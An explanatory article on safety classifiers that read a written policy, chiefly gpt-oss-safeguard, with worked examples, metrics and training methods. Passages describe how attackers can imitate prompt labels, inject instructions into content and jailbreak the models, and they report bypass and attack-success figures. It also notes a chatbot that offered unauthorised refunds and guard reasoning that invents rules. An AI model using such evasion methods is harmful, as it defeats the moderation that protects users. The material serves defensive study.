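# Safety classifiers that read a written policy and reason about it

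## Fixed classifiers and classifiers that read their rules

A guard model judges whether a text breaks a set of rules. Developers add guards to chatbots and other systems built on large language models (LLMs), which are AI models that generate text piece by piece, and online platforms use guards to check what their users post. The policy is the written rules, including their definitions and exceptions. The content is the text being judged, and anyone may have written it, including someone trying to avoid detection. The verdict is the guard's answer, either safe or unsafe, sometimes with a score or the number of the broken rule.

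Many safety classifiers learn a fixed set of categories in training. Others read the policy as part of their input each time they run, so a developer can write the rules and change them later. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the best-known of the second kind, also writes out its reasoning before it answers.

### Where a guard sits

A guard can check a user's message before it reaches the chatbot, either blocking or forwarding it, and can also check the chatbot's reply. *RSafe* (2025), a paper on guards that reason, defines the task around both checks, which can give different results for the same exchange. In *Llama Guard*, the paper that introduced Meta's guard of that name, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) give the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that recommends stealing one from the zoo. The question is harmless, but the reply is criminal planning.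 Llama Guard therefore gets a differently worded instruction for each check.

An AI agent, meaning an LLM that acts through tools such as a payment system, adds a third place to run a classifier, just before the agent acts. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), the guard reads the user's request, the proposed tool call, the policy and the visible state of the system, then rates the call on a five-step scale from "pass" to "block" before it runs. The guard needs to know more than which tool the agent wants to use, since the policy may permit transfers in general but forbid one of the proposed size.

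On a platform, the guard reads a stream of posts and applies a policy that can be very long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and more than 26,000 in Meta's. Harmful posts are also rare. The researchers read 1,000 randomly chosen Bluesky posts and judged 2.7% of them unsafe.

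How much harm an error does depends on where the classifier is used. If a guard in front of a chatbot misses a harmful request, the chatbot may still refuse it, but a harmful tool call that a guard misses may lose money. A false alarm turns away a legitimate user or stops a legitimate task halfway. Errors do less harm when people review conversations afterwards, because a miss leaves a violation undiscovered and a false alarm wastes a reviewer's time. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier built for this kind of review.

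### Counting the errors

Suppose a guard reads 100 harmful texts and 100 harmless ones, and flags 80 of the harmful and 10 of the harmless. Its recall, the share of harmful texts that it flags, is 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless texts that it flags, is 10%. Of its 90 flags 80 are right, a precision of 89%. F1 folds precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.89 × 0.80 / (0.89 + 0.80) ≈ 0.84

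Now an attacker adds a few lines to each harmful text. The 20 texts that the guard already missed are not counted. If the guard now passes 60 of the 80 that it used to flag, the bypass rate is 60/80, or 75%. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) uses this definition. The bypass rate measures the share of a guard's original detections that an attack removes, so it doesn't show how much the guard detected before the attack. A guard that flags only five harmful texts in a hundred, and still flags those five under attack, has a bypass rate of zero.

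F1 can also mislead, because it depends on the mix of harmful and harmless texts. If the same imaginary guard checks 1,000 posts at Bluesky's rate of harm, it catches about 22 of the 27 harmful posts but also flags about 97 of the 973 harmless ones. Fewer than one in five flags is correct, and F1 falls from 0.84 to about 0.30, even though the guard is as good as before.

Many guards return a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which a text counts as unsafe. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate, so a comparison between guards is fairer if it holds one of them constant. Ovalle and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe items. Their own Iris Content Guard and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model, had almost the same F1 on user requests, 88.8% and 88.5%. But at the 5% limit, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful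 requests and DeepSeek caught 46.6%, which is a good reason not to choose a guard on F1 alone. The test set and the policy both come from Reflection, the company behind Iris, so the size of that gap deserves some caution.

### One change of rule

A fixed classifier is a guard whose makers set its categories during training. It reads no developer-written policy when it runs. To build one, a developer typically collects thousands of examples, has them labelled safe or unsafe under some policy, and trains the model to match the labels. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, the classifier never sees the policy, so it has to infer the boundary from what the unsafe examples share and how they differ from the safe ones. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes this approach as the long-standing industry standard for moderation that uses algorithms.

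Iris is a recent example of a fixed classifier. Its training set had 60,361 records labelled by a jury of LLMs and another 106,978 with probabilities from a larger "teacher" model. In use, it receives only the conversation and returns 14 scores, one for each category of harm.

A policy-reading guard receives the policy as an input each time. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) writes that input as a plain concatenation:

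q = concat(instruction; policy; content)

The guard then estimates the probability that the content violates the policy. A new policy changes the question but not the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

Suppose the moderators of a video-game forum that bans posts about cheating notice that the ban also catches players who warn others about a new cheat, and decide to permit warnings. With a fixed classifier, someone has to find and relabel the warnings among the old examples, collect more because the old set probably holds few, retrain the model, and check that it has not become worse at classifying other posts. With a policy-reading guard, a moderator adds a sentence to the policy: "Players may warn others about a cheat if they do not explain how to use it." The guard reads the new rule along with the next post.

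Classifiers that read their rules are attractive because editing the policy is supposed to change their verdicts. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) acknowledges this appeal but argues that writing what looks like a hard rule only adds one more instruction to a stack of instructions that may conflict. Testing is needed to show whether editing a rule actually changes the verdict. OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

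The case for a classifier that reads its policy is strongest when examples are scarce, when the rules keep changing, or when one classifier serves many customers. Nobody could list every customer's rules before training. For example, *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) mentions a human-resources chatbot that must not discriminate in hiring and a financial adviser that must include regulatory disclaimers.

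### Reading a policy and reasoning about it

A reasoning guard writes out a chain of thought, the intermediate text in which a model works towards its answer, before it gives a verdict. Because gpt-oss-safeguard both reasons and reads a policy, it is tempting to treat the two as one feature. They come apart, and guards exist in all four combinations:

| | Gives the verdict directly | Reasons before the verdict |
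|---|---|---|
| **Reads no developer-written policy** | Llama Guard, with its standard categories | GuardReasoner |
| **Reads the developer's policy at each use** | Shieldstral | gpt-oss-safeguard |

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) present a model that reasons without reading a policy. It receives a standing instruction, a user's prompt and a chatbot's response. It writes out its reasoning, then labels the prompt and the response as harmful or not and indicates whether the chatbot refused. The researchers argue that reasoning frees the guard from a fixed list of categories, since it can recognise kinds of harm that no list names. That may well be true, but following a particular list is a different ability, and GuardReasoner's standard input has no place for a rule change such as a forum's decision to permit warnings about cheats.

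Shieldstral, from the French company Mistral AI, is the reverse case. According to *Shieldstral* (2026), the developer writes an instruction about strictness and a yes-or-no question about the content, and the model returns one score, computed from the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no". It writes no reasoning. CoPE-B-A4B, from the company Zentropi, works similarly with long policy documents and answers in a single token, according to ROOST, a non-profit that promotes open safety tools.

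Llama Guard's place in the table needs a qualification, because its list of categories is in the prompt and developers could already change it in 2023. Inan and colleagues trained the model for this by randomly removing categories from the prompt. When they removed the categories that an example violated, they changed its label to "safe", so that the model would learn to classify using only the categories in the prompt.

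Llama Guard's developers then tested it on a dataset built around OpenAI's categories, measuring performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 when the prompt also included descriptions and a few examples for each category. OpenAI's own classifier scored 0.856. The idea of a classifier that reads its rules therefore dates back to Llama Guard, although switching to OpenAI's categories alone raised its score by only 0.01.

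The Llama Guard family did less well in a later test, in which Majumdar and colleagues gave Llama Guard 4 the whole Bluesky policy in place of its own categories. Its F1 on the random posts rose from 0.14 to 0.24, but the general-purpose model Meta had based it on reached 0.44 with the same policy, so a guard that can accept a policy isn't necessarily easy to steer with one. Shieldstral, which was trained to handle changing policies, also did poorly in this test. It found 96% of the unsafe posts but flagged about a third of all posts, and its F1 was 0.13.

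Later models filled the other cells of the table in the years after Llama Guard. GuardReasoner added reasoning in January 2025, and gpt-oss-safeguard combined reasoning with a developer's own policy that October. Much of the work in 2026 aimed to let classifiers read a policy without the delay that reasoning adds. CoPE-B-A4B and Shieldstral left out the reasoning, while Li and colleagues compressed it into ten internal states that the model never writes out as text.

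Musubi released PolicyLM in October 2026. It is a decision model, which returns a probability for each of several options written by the caller and generates no text. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes it as fast enough for live chat, which had long relied on fixed classifiers because generative models take seconds per check. Developers still release fixed classifiers, such as Iris, which Reflection published in November 2026.

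### What the attacker controls

The relevant attacker for a guard controls only the content. Kanwat specifies that this attacker cannot change the guard's weights, the developer's instructions and questions, or the threshold. *AgentPolicyForge* makes the same assumption for agents, where the attacker writes the request but cannot change the policy or the tool descriptions. The content can be a chat message, a web page that the system retrieves, or a result that a tool returns, so the attacker may never interact with the system directly.

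The attacker wants the guard to label a text "safe" while the harmful request in it stays readable, because the system behind the guard still has to act on that request. Studies differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. A weak attacker sees no scores and may have to guess the policy. A strong one knows the defence and can test attempts against a copy of the guard, which is realistic for models like gpt-oss-safeguard that anyone can download. Having a copy does not let the attacker alter the guard that the developer runs.

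An attacker who controls the content has more power because the guard cannot always tell that content from its instructions. An LLM receives the policy and the content as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama Guard marks the beginning and end of the conversation with plain-text lines, and Shieldstral labels its three fields, but an attacker can type those same lines and labels. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a guard that takes the policy in the system instruction and the untrusted record in a separate, delimited region. This relies on a role boundary, the marked division in a prompt between system, developer and user messages. Content cannot cross that boundary by imitating a label, but the model still processes both sides together, and only its training makes it treat them differently.

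Developers solved a similar problem more thoroughly in older software. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares LLMs with databases that take commands in SQL. Attackers used to enter commands in form fields, and the database would run them. Parameterised queries ended this wherever developers adopted them, because they give the database the data separately from the command, so it cannot execute the data. An LLM has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far.

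Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn the point into mathematics. Suppose an ideal observer looks at the model's internal representation of a piece of text and guesses whether it came from the trusted or the untrusted part, with both equally likely. The lowest achievable error is

P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of representation have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. Any overlap leaves some error. At the model's input the overlap is certain, because the word "the" maps to the same vector whoever wrote it. Deeper in the model, where position and context have mixed in, the three authors assume the overlap and do not prove it, and that is where the verdict takes shape. Their theorem also concerns guarantees: it rules out perfect protection for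 models of this design and leaves open how often a given attack works.

Guards face a further difficulty because a policy-reading guard has to interpret the content closely and compare it with the policy, so the model must process the two together, whereas a database can store a customer's name without interpreting it. A fixed classifier like Iris at least has no policy text in its input for an attacker to imitate. Llama Guard's input does include its categories, and Inan and colleagues warned in 2023 that prompt injection, text in the content that works as an instruction, might alter or bypass its intended use.

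## How gpt-oss-safeguard turns a policy and a text into a verdict

gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of models that anyone can download and run. The larger has 117 billion weights and fits on one data-centre graphics chip. The smaller has 21 billion and answers faster. OpenAI made both by further training gpt-oss, its general-purpose open models, to judge text against a written policy. LM Studio's *gpt-oss-safeguard*, a download page for people who run models on their own computers, lists 12 GB of memory as the minimum for the smaller one, so even a small forum could run it without renting a server.

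### Writing the policy

The video-game forum from the earlier example wanted to ban posts about cheating but allow players to warn each other. A human moderator who knows the game could work from that sentence. A guard needs more detail. The tutorial *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, which draws on OpenAI's usage guide, recommends four parts: an instruction that states the task and the form of the answer, definitions of the key terms, criteria for what breaks the policy and what doesn't, and four to six short examples close to the boundary. An invented policy for the forum might look like this:

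> **Instructions.** Decide whether the post breaks this policy. Return JSON with the fields "violation" (1 or 0), "rule" and "rationale".
>
> **Definitions.** A cheat is any software, or any deliberate use of a bug, that gives a player an advantage the game's makers did not intend.
>
> **Violates (1).** V1: offering, selling or linking to a cheat. V2: explaining how to use a cheat.
>
> **Safe (0).** S1: warning others about a cheat without explaining how to use it. S2: discussing tactics that the game allows.
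>
> **Examples.** "Free aimbot, link in my profile": 1. "Tap reload while you fire and you can shoot through doors": 1. "Someone in ranked has an aimbot, be careful": 0. "Where do you hide on the Harbour map?": 0.

This policy is perhaps 150 tokens long. Based on early testing, the tutorial recommends 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 English words, but says the model still gives reasonable output with policies of around 10,000 tokens. It offers these figures as a starting point and tells developers to experiment. Bluesky's policy is several times the recommended length but well under 10,000 tokens. Meta's is over 10,000, so a moderator would have to shorten it or split it by topic.

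The tutorial also warns against qualifiers such as "generally" and "usually", because they leave the guard to decide when an exception applies. For posts that really are ambiguous, the policy can offer a third answer that sends them to a human.

OpenAI says in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) that even experienced teams often struggle to write rules this precise. It therefore published ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard on six topics, including graphic violence, dangerous challenges and romantic or violent roleplay. Developers can use the policies as they are, but OpenAI encourages them to adapt the wording to their own products.

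### Sending the policy and the post

The developer sends the policy and the post in harmony, OpenAI's prompt format for these models, which do not work correctly without it. Harmony gives every message a role. The system message comes from the company that hosts the model, the developer message from the application's developer, and the user message from its users. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) explains that the company collected examples in which these messages conflicted, then trained the models to follow the system message over the developer message, and the developer message over the user message.

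The post goes in the user message. The policy goes in either the system message or the developer message, both of which take priority over the user message. Published examples differ on which to use. *gpt-oss-safeguard*, a page in the documentation of the software company Mozilla.ai, puts the policy in the system message. The benchmark *SafePyramid* (2026), which tests guards on policies supplied in the prompt, puts it in the developer message.

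A developer can lose that advantage by accident. *openai/gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, a guide from Groq, which hosts the smaller model, includes a sample policy that ends with a placeholder for the content. The sample code leaves the placeholder empty and sends the content separately, as the user message. A developer who copied the policy and filled in the placeholder would put a stranger's post inside the message that the model has learned to obey first.

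The developer also sets the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. Higher effort lets the model reason for longer but delays the verdict. Ovalle and colleagues ran both sizes of the model at high effort when comparing them with Iris.

The model then generates its chain of thought, followed by the final answer. Harmony keeps these in separate channels, so the forum's software can act on the answer without searching through the reasoning. OpenAI intends the raw chain of thought for developers and safety staff and advises against showing it to ordinary users.

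The form of the answer depends on what the developer asks for. Groq asks for JSON, a text format that programs can read easily, with named fields for a 1 or 0, the category of violation and a one-sentence rationale. The model writes this rationale as part of the answer, after the chain of thought. Mozilla.ai's software asks the model to end with a single word, "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". If the software finds neither word, it treats the content as unsafe, so a garbled reply can block a harmless post but can't let a harmful one through.

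Neither form includes a probability, so the forum has no threshold to adjust. A moderator who wants a stricter guard has to write a stricter policy. The policy could also ask for a severity level, but a label such as "high" doesn't correspond to a particular probability that the verdict is right.

### Three posts

Suppose three posts reach the forum on the same evening. The last column gives the verdict that the invented policy calls for.

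| Post | Rule that applies | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Selling a wallhack for the new season. Nobody has caught it yet. Message me." | V1, selling a cheat | 1 |
| "People are walking through walls on Harbour. Stay out of ranked until there's a patch." | S1, a warning | 0 |
| "Warning: on Harbour they crouch behind the crane, swap weapons twice and drop through the wall. Report them." | S1 or V2 | 1, on a strict reading |

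The first two posts are easy, and a fixed classifier with a few hundred examples could probably handle them. The third is a warning by intention, but any reader can follow it as a recipe. A good chain of thought would work through the policy in order. The post warns other players, so S1 might protect it. But S1 covers only warnings that do not explain how to use the cheat, and this post lists the steps, so V2 applies. The final answer would then be something like this:

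`{"violation": 1, "rule": "V2", "rationale": "The post warns players but gives the steps of the exploit."}`

The model could instead treat the post as a description of what cheaters do, find no explanation addressed to the reader, and return 0. This reading is defensible because the policy doesn't define "explaining". A moderator who sees the unwanted verdict can look in the chain of thought for the step that led to it, then add a definition to the policy, such as "A post explains a cheat if a reader could repeat it from the post alone." OpenAI presents this ability to read the reasoning and revise the policy repeatedly as one of the model's main attractions.

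Moderators should treat the chain of thought only as a clue. OpenAI put no direct training pressure on it, hoping to keep it useful for understanding how the model reaches its labels. As a result, it can contain invented material, including language that does not match the policy in the prompt. For example, the reasoning about the third post might cite a rule against accusing other players that is not in the forum's policy.

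### The internal tool behind the open models

OpenAI first built a guard of this kind, called Safety Reasoner, for its own products. It trained the model by reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Safety Reasoner read a policy and a piece of content, reasoned about them, and gave a label. If the label matched the judgement of human experts, the model was rewarded, and training made similar reasoning more likely. Unlike a fixed classifier trained on the same labels, Safety Reasoner was given the policy and practised applying it.

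OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner to check images and videos step by step while its models generate them, and to sort the replies of systems such as GPT-5 into detailed categories. It often launches a new model under a strict policy and relaxes the policy as it learns more about the actual risks. In some launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute.

OpenAI calls gpt-oss-safeguard an "open-weight implementation" of this approach, but it has said less about how it trained the open models than about Safety Reasoner. It describes them as versions of gpt-oss trained to reason from a supplied policy, but it has not published the training data, the reward or the policies used in training. The results below show that the open models are not simply copies of Safety Reasoner, though it is reasonable to assume that they were trained in a similar way.

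The October 2025 models still appear to be the current ones. The teen-safety release of March 2026 added policies but did not change the models, and Ovalle and colleagues still used the original pair as baselines in November 2026. In the same month, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a separate classifier that detects child sexual abuse material in images and does not replace gpt-oss-safeguard.

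### How deliberative alignment differs

Deliberative alignment, another OpenAI method that combines written policies with reasoning, is sometimes confused with this approach, but it trains the model that answers the user. The tutorial *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard* explains that the developers first put the relevant policy in the prompt and have a model generate answers whose reasoning refers to it. They then delete the policy from the prompt and train the model on the user's request, the reasoning and the answer. The model learns the content of the rules because it has to produce policy-based reasoning without a policy to read. Then, during a round of reinforcement learning, a second model that is given the policy scores the answers.

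By the end of training, the policy is in the model's weights. If the game's makers trained a help chatbot this way and a player asked how to get through the wall on Harbour, the chatbot would recall their cheating rule and decline to explain. To change the rule, they would have to retrain the chatbot. A chatbot trained by deliberative alignment resembles a fixed classifier in this respect, even though it reasons about rules in words. gpt-oss-safeguard instead gets the rule with each call, and it gives a verdict on text that somebody else wrote.

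The tutorial blurs this distinction by presenting deliberative alignment as the training idea that lets gpt-oss-safeguard apply a developer's policy. OpenAI's announcement uses the term only for its "primary reasoning models", which respond to users, and describes the training on expert labels separately. The company combines the two methods by training the chatbot to learn and follow the rules and using Safety Reasoner to check its output.

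### Accuracy in OpenAI's tests

OpenAI published three sets of results with the October 2025 release. The first comes from an internal test and the other two from public datasets: a moderation set that OpenAI released in 2022, and ToxicChat, a collection of messages that users sent to an open-source chatbot.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
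| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scoring behind the low figures in the first column is strict. OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the labels under all of them matched the reference labels. If the forum also had policies on harassment and spam, a guard that correctly flagged the wallhack advertisement as cheating and cleared it of harassment, but missed that it was also spam, would score nothing for that post.

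If a model is right on each policy with probability a, and its errors on k policies are independent, it gets all of them right with probability

E = aᵏ

OpenAI does not give the number of policies. If there were ten, an exact-match score of 46.3% would mean an accuracy of about 92.6% on each policy, because 0.926¹⁰ ≈ 0.463. With five policies, the accuracy on each would be about 85.7%, and with twenty, about 96.2%.

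The errors are unlikely to be independent, since a confusing text tends to cause mistakes under several policies at once, so the accuracy on each policy is lower than the formula's estimate. If a model got every failed text wrong under all ten policies, its accuracy on each policy would be 46.3%. At the other extreme, if it got every failed text wrong under just one policy, its average accuracy would be 94.6%.

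Even 92.6% is less impressive than it sounds. If each test item broke exactly one of the ten policies, a guard that always answered "safe" would be right 90% of the time on the individual policies. Its exact-match score would be zero, so the strict scoring is useful for detecting such a guard. The column is more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often a forum with one policy would get a wrong verdict.

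OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard by training its gpt-oss models further. The extra training raised multi-policy accuracy by 13.8 points for the larger model and 11.5 for the smaller, and raised scores on the two public sets by between 2.5 and 4.2 points. It evidently helped most when the model had to keep several policies apart. But the multi-policy test used OpenAI's own policies, and the company does not say whether the training used them too, so a developer with very different rules might see a smaller gain.

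Model size mattered much less. The larger model scored 2.7 points higher than the smaller one on the internal test, tied with it on the 2022 set, and scored slightly lower on ToxicChat. The smaller model looks like the sensible choice for most forums, and Mozilla.ai makes it the default.

OpenAI found it especially surprising that both models outperformed gpt-5-thinking, a far larger general-purpose model. The smaller model led by 0.4 points, and OpenAI published no margin of error for this test, so it is safer to say that it matched gpt-5-thinking. The larger model's lead of 3.1 points is more convincing. Both models also scored well below Safety Reasoner on the internal test, so the open release does not give developers everything OpenAI has.

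On the 2022 set, the two open models and Safety Reasoner performed almost equally, and OpenAI notes that the difference was not statistically significant. On ToxicChat, gpt-5-thinking and Safety Reasoner did slightly better than the open models. Other people had labelled the texts in both public sets before OpenAI chose the policies for this test. OpenAI used its internal policies for the 2022 set, with one adapted to allow for later changes, and a short prompt that it wrote by hand for ToxicChat. F1 counts a guard's disagreement with a label as an error whether the guard misread the policy or correctly applied it to a text that the labellers judged by a different standard.

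F1 also doesn't show what share of harmless texts a guard flags, and OpenAI's report gives no false-positive rates. In Mozilla.ai's own tests, the guard's F1 on the moderation set was 82.5%, close to OpenAI's figure. Mozilla.ai also tested the guard on XSTest and OR-Bench, two collections of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and it flagged 10% of the first and 44% of the second. These sets consist of the cases most likely to cause false alarms, so the rates on ordinary posts should be much lower. Mozilla.ai does not list the policy it used, and a more carefully worded one could change the results. Still, 44% is high enough that a forum should test its policy on a batch of its own innocent posts before it lets the guard delete anything.

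OpenAI itself names two limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. First, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it, so the company suggests that training one may be worth the time for more complex risks. This is slightly at odds with its claim that gpt-oss-safeguard does especially well in nuanced domains that are hard for smaller classifiers, unless developers in those domains have few labeled examples. Second, reasoning takes time and computing power, which makes it hard to run the model on everything a large platform publishes. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner evaluates.

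### Jailbreak tests of the models as chatbots

The October 2025 report also includes results for gpt-oss-safeguard used as a chatbot and given jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce content it would normally refuse. OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests, sent them to the larger and smaller models, and had other models check the replies. The larger model's replies were safe in 98% to 99% of cases, depending on the type of harm, and the smaller model's in 92% to 96%. Because the models were replying to requests rather than classifying text, these results are not evidence that they resist attack when used as guards.

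The networking and security company Cisco ran a tougher test and got much worse results. A single hostile prompt succeeded 12.3% of the time against the larger model and 17.6% against the smaller one. When the attacker could continue the conversation and refine the request, those figures rose to 78.6% and 91.8%. The ordinary gpt-oss models did somewhat better at both sizes. Cisco tested the models without custom prompts or outside filters.

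Both companies say gpt-oss-safeguard is not meant for chat, but they tested it as a chatbot because anyone who downloads the models can use them that way. A jailbreak of a chatbot succeeds when the model writes something harmful, such as the code for a wallhack, whereas an attack on a guard succeeds when the model reads an advertisement for a wallhack and answers 0. A model could refuse every request to write cheats and still be easily manipulated into passing the advertisement, or the reverse. Neither set of figures can therefore be used as a bypass rate.

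OpenAI's language test has the same limitation. OpenAI asked the models general-knowledge questions in 14 languages, and it cautions that the scores do not directly measure classification under a policy. A forum with posts in Swahili or Yoruba, the two languages with the lowest scores, would have to test how well the guard classifies posts in those languages.

One group of chat tests comes closer to how the guard is used. In these tests, a user message was designed to make the model break an instruction in the system or developer message. On them, gpt-oss-safeguard tended to do worse than the gpt-oss models OpenAI made it from.

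## How guards are trained to reason and to follow changing rules

OpenAI has not published the data or the reward used to train gpt-oss-safeguard, but the developers of several smaller guards describe their training in detail. GuardReasoner, from January 2025, was trained to reason about one fixed idea of harm. Later guards also had to learn that the verdict on a text depends on the rules supplied with it, which requires a different kind of training data.

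### Training on written reasoning

Liu and colleagues started with four public datasets of requests to chatbots, many with replies. The datasets had labels such as "harmful" but no reasons. To get the reasons, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each exchange with its correct labels and told it to write the steps that lead to those labels, keeping each step as small as possible. This produced 127,544 samples with 460,659 reasoning steps, about 3.6 per sample.

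GPT-4o received each label before writing its reasoning, so the reasoning probably supports the label even when the label is wrong. A guard trained on this reasoning learns to justify whatever the original labellers decided.

In the first stage of training, the model learns to reproduce the reasoning and the labels:

L = −E log P(R, Y | I, X, S)

Here I is the instruction, X the user's request, S the chatbot's reply, R the reasoning and Y the labels. E is the average over the training samples. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to GPT-4o's reasoning followed by the correct labels.

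GuardReasoner always uses the same instruction, I, which tells the model to think step by step but doesn't define "harmful" or list any categories. GuardReasoner therefore gets no policy in training or in use. Its standard of harm comes from the labels in those four datasets and from whatever the underlying Llama model had already learned.

### Practice on hard samples

The second stage concentrates on samples that the model gets right only some of the time. In the earlier exchange about buying a tiger, the question is harmless, but the chatbot's reply recommends theft. Suppose the model classifies this exchange four times. Three times it reasons that the question is innocent and labels the reply harmless too, and once it identifies the theft. The sample counts as hard because the model's answers are mixed. If all four had been wrong, this search would have skipped the sample because the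 model would have had no correct answer of its own to learn from.

To find more hard samples, Liu and colleagues trained three extra models on different parts of the data and added the samples that were hard for those models. They ended up with between 14,000 and 23,000 pairs of outputs, depending on the size of the guard, each with one correct and one incorrect output chosen at random.

The model then learns from the pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes the better of two outputs more likely and the worse one less likely:

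L = −E α log σ(A − B)

A = β log [P(correct output) / P₀(correct output)]

B = β log [P(incorrect output) / P₀(incorrect output)]

P is the probability under the model being trained, and P₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from the end of the first stage. An output includes both the reasoning and the labels. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.01.

The weight α depends on how often the model failed:

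α = 1 + Norm(number incorrect − number correct, γ)

Norm rescales the difference to between −γ and γ, where γ is 0.2. The tiger sample's difference is 3 − 1 = 2, the largest possible for a hard sample with four attempts. If Norm scales in proportion, the tiger sample's weight α is 1.2, and a sample that the model got right three times out of four has a weight of 0.8. The hardest samples would then count 1.5 times as much as the easiest.

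At the start of the stage, P equals P₀, so A and B are both zero and the loss on the tiger pair is 1.2 × 0.693 ≈ 0.83. If training makes the correct output twenty times more likely and the incorrect one twenty times less likely, A becomes 0.01 × ln 20 ≈ 0.03, B becomes −0.03, and the loss falls only to about 0.80. Because β is so small, the loss still rewards further change after a large one, so the model can drift far from its starting point. Liu and colleagues mixed the first-stage loss back in to keep the model from collapsing.

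For the largest guard, which has 8 billion weights (8B), the second stage raised the average F1 from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the first stage evidently accounted for most of the guard's performance.

### GuardReasoner's scores in January 2025

Liu and colleagues tested the guard on 13 benchmarks: six of harmful requests, five of harmful replies and two of refusals. The figures below are average F1 scores in per cent, and those for GPT-4o are from the version prompted to think step by step.

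| Model | Requests | Replies | Refusals | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner 8B | 81.09 | 81.22 | 89.96 | 84.09 |
| WildGuard 7B | 77.99 | 77.95 | 89.94 | 81.96 |
| GPT-4o | 78.00 | 74.45 | 83.41 | 78.62 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 68.47 | 64.97 | 56.32 | 63.25 |

GuardReasoner beat GPT-4o, the model that wrote its training data, by 5.47 points. (The paper's abstract gives 5.74, which looks like a mistake.) It beat Llama Guard 3, built on the same Llama model, by 20.84 points. More than half of the margin over Llama Guard 3 comes from the refusal tests, and Llama Guard labels text only as safe or unsafe, not as a refusal. The gap was still large on the other tests, at 12.6 points for requests and 16.3 for replies. WildGuard, a guard that writes no reasoning, was only 2.1 points behind GuardReasoner.

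Six of the 13 benchmarks also come from the same collections as GuardReasoner's training data. On OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, which does not, GuardReasoner scored 72.0%, against 79.7% for Llama Guard 3. One plausible explanation is that OpenAI's labellers used a different standard for what counts as harmful, which GuardReasoner could not apply because its input did not include a policy.

Liu and colleagues blame some of GuardReasoner's errors on bad labels. After three people relabelled the disputed items, its overall score rose to 90.98%. But the relabellers looked only at items where GuardReasoner disagreed with the original label, and they could read its explanation while deciding. Their changes could only have raised the score, so the new figure is poor evidence of how accurate the guard is, although the relabelling does give good evidence that the benchmarks contain mistakes.

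### One text, two labels

The forum post "People are walking through walls on Harbour. Stay out of ranked until there's a patch" breaks a policy that bans all posts about cheating but is allowed under a later policy that permits warnings. If a training set contains this post with only one label, a model can learn the label from the post without using the policy.

Suppose instead that the post appears equally often under both policies. A model that ignores the policy can then do no better than give each label a probability of one half, which gives an average loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Reading the policy can bring the loss close to zero, so training on such pairs penalizes a model for ignoring it.

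*SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem. Guards trained on fixed labels tend to learn a shortcut from surface patterns to verdicts, so adding a new policy to the prompt may not change the verdict. The guards below differ considerably in how thoroughly their training data prevents them from learning that shortcut.

### Training on thousands of policies

Air Canada had to honour refunds that its chatbot had mistakenly offered to customers. Standard lists of harms don't include offering refunds. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) use the case in *DynaGuard* to argue for a guard that enforces whatever rules a company writes.

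About 500 handwritten rules were expanded to 5,000 with the help of LLMs, then combined into 40,000 policies. A typical policy has three or four rules, but some have more than 80. LLMs then wrote conversations between users and company chatbots to go with the policies. In some, the user tries to talk the chatbot into breaking a rule.

Labelling these conversations was difficult, because LLMs make more mistakes when they judge many rules at once. The researchers had GPT-4o judge one rule at a time and combined the results. If yᵢ is 1 when the chatbot breaks rule i and 0 otherwise, the label for the whole policy is

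y = max(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ)

DynaGuard has to produce y directly from the full list of rules. Small error rates on each rule add up when the list is long. The policies in the test set average about 14 rules. If a guard wrongly flagged a breach of each rule 1% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.99¹⁴ ≈ 13% of conversations that break no rules.

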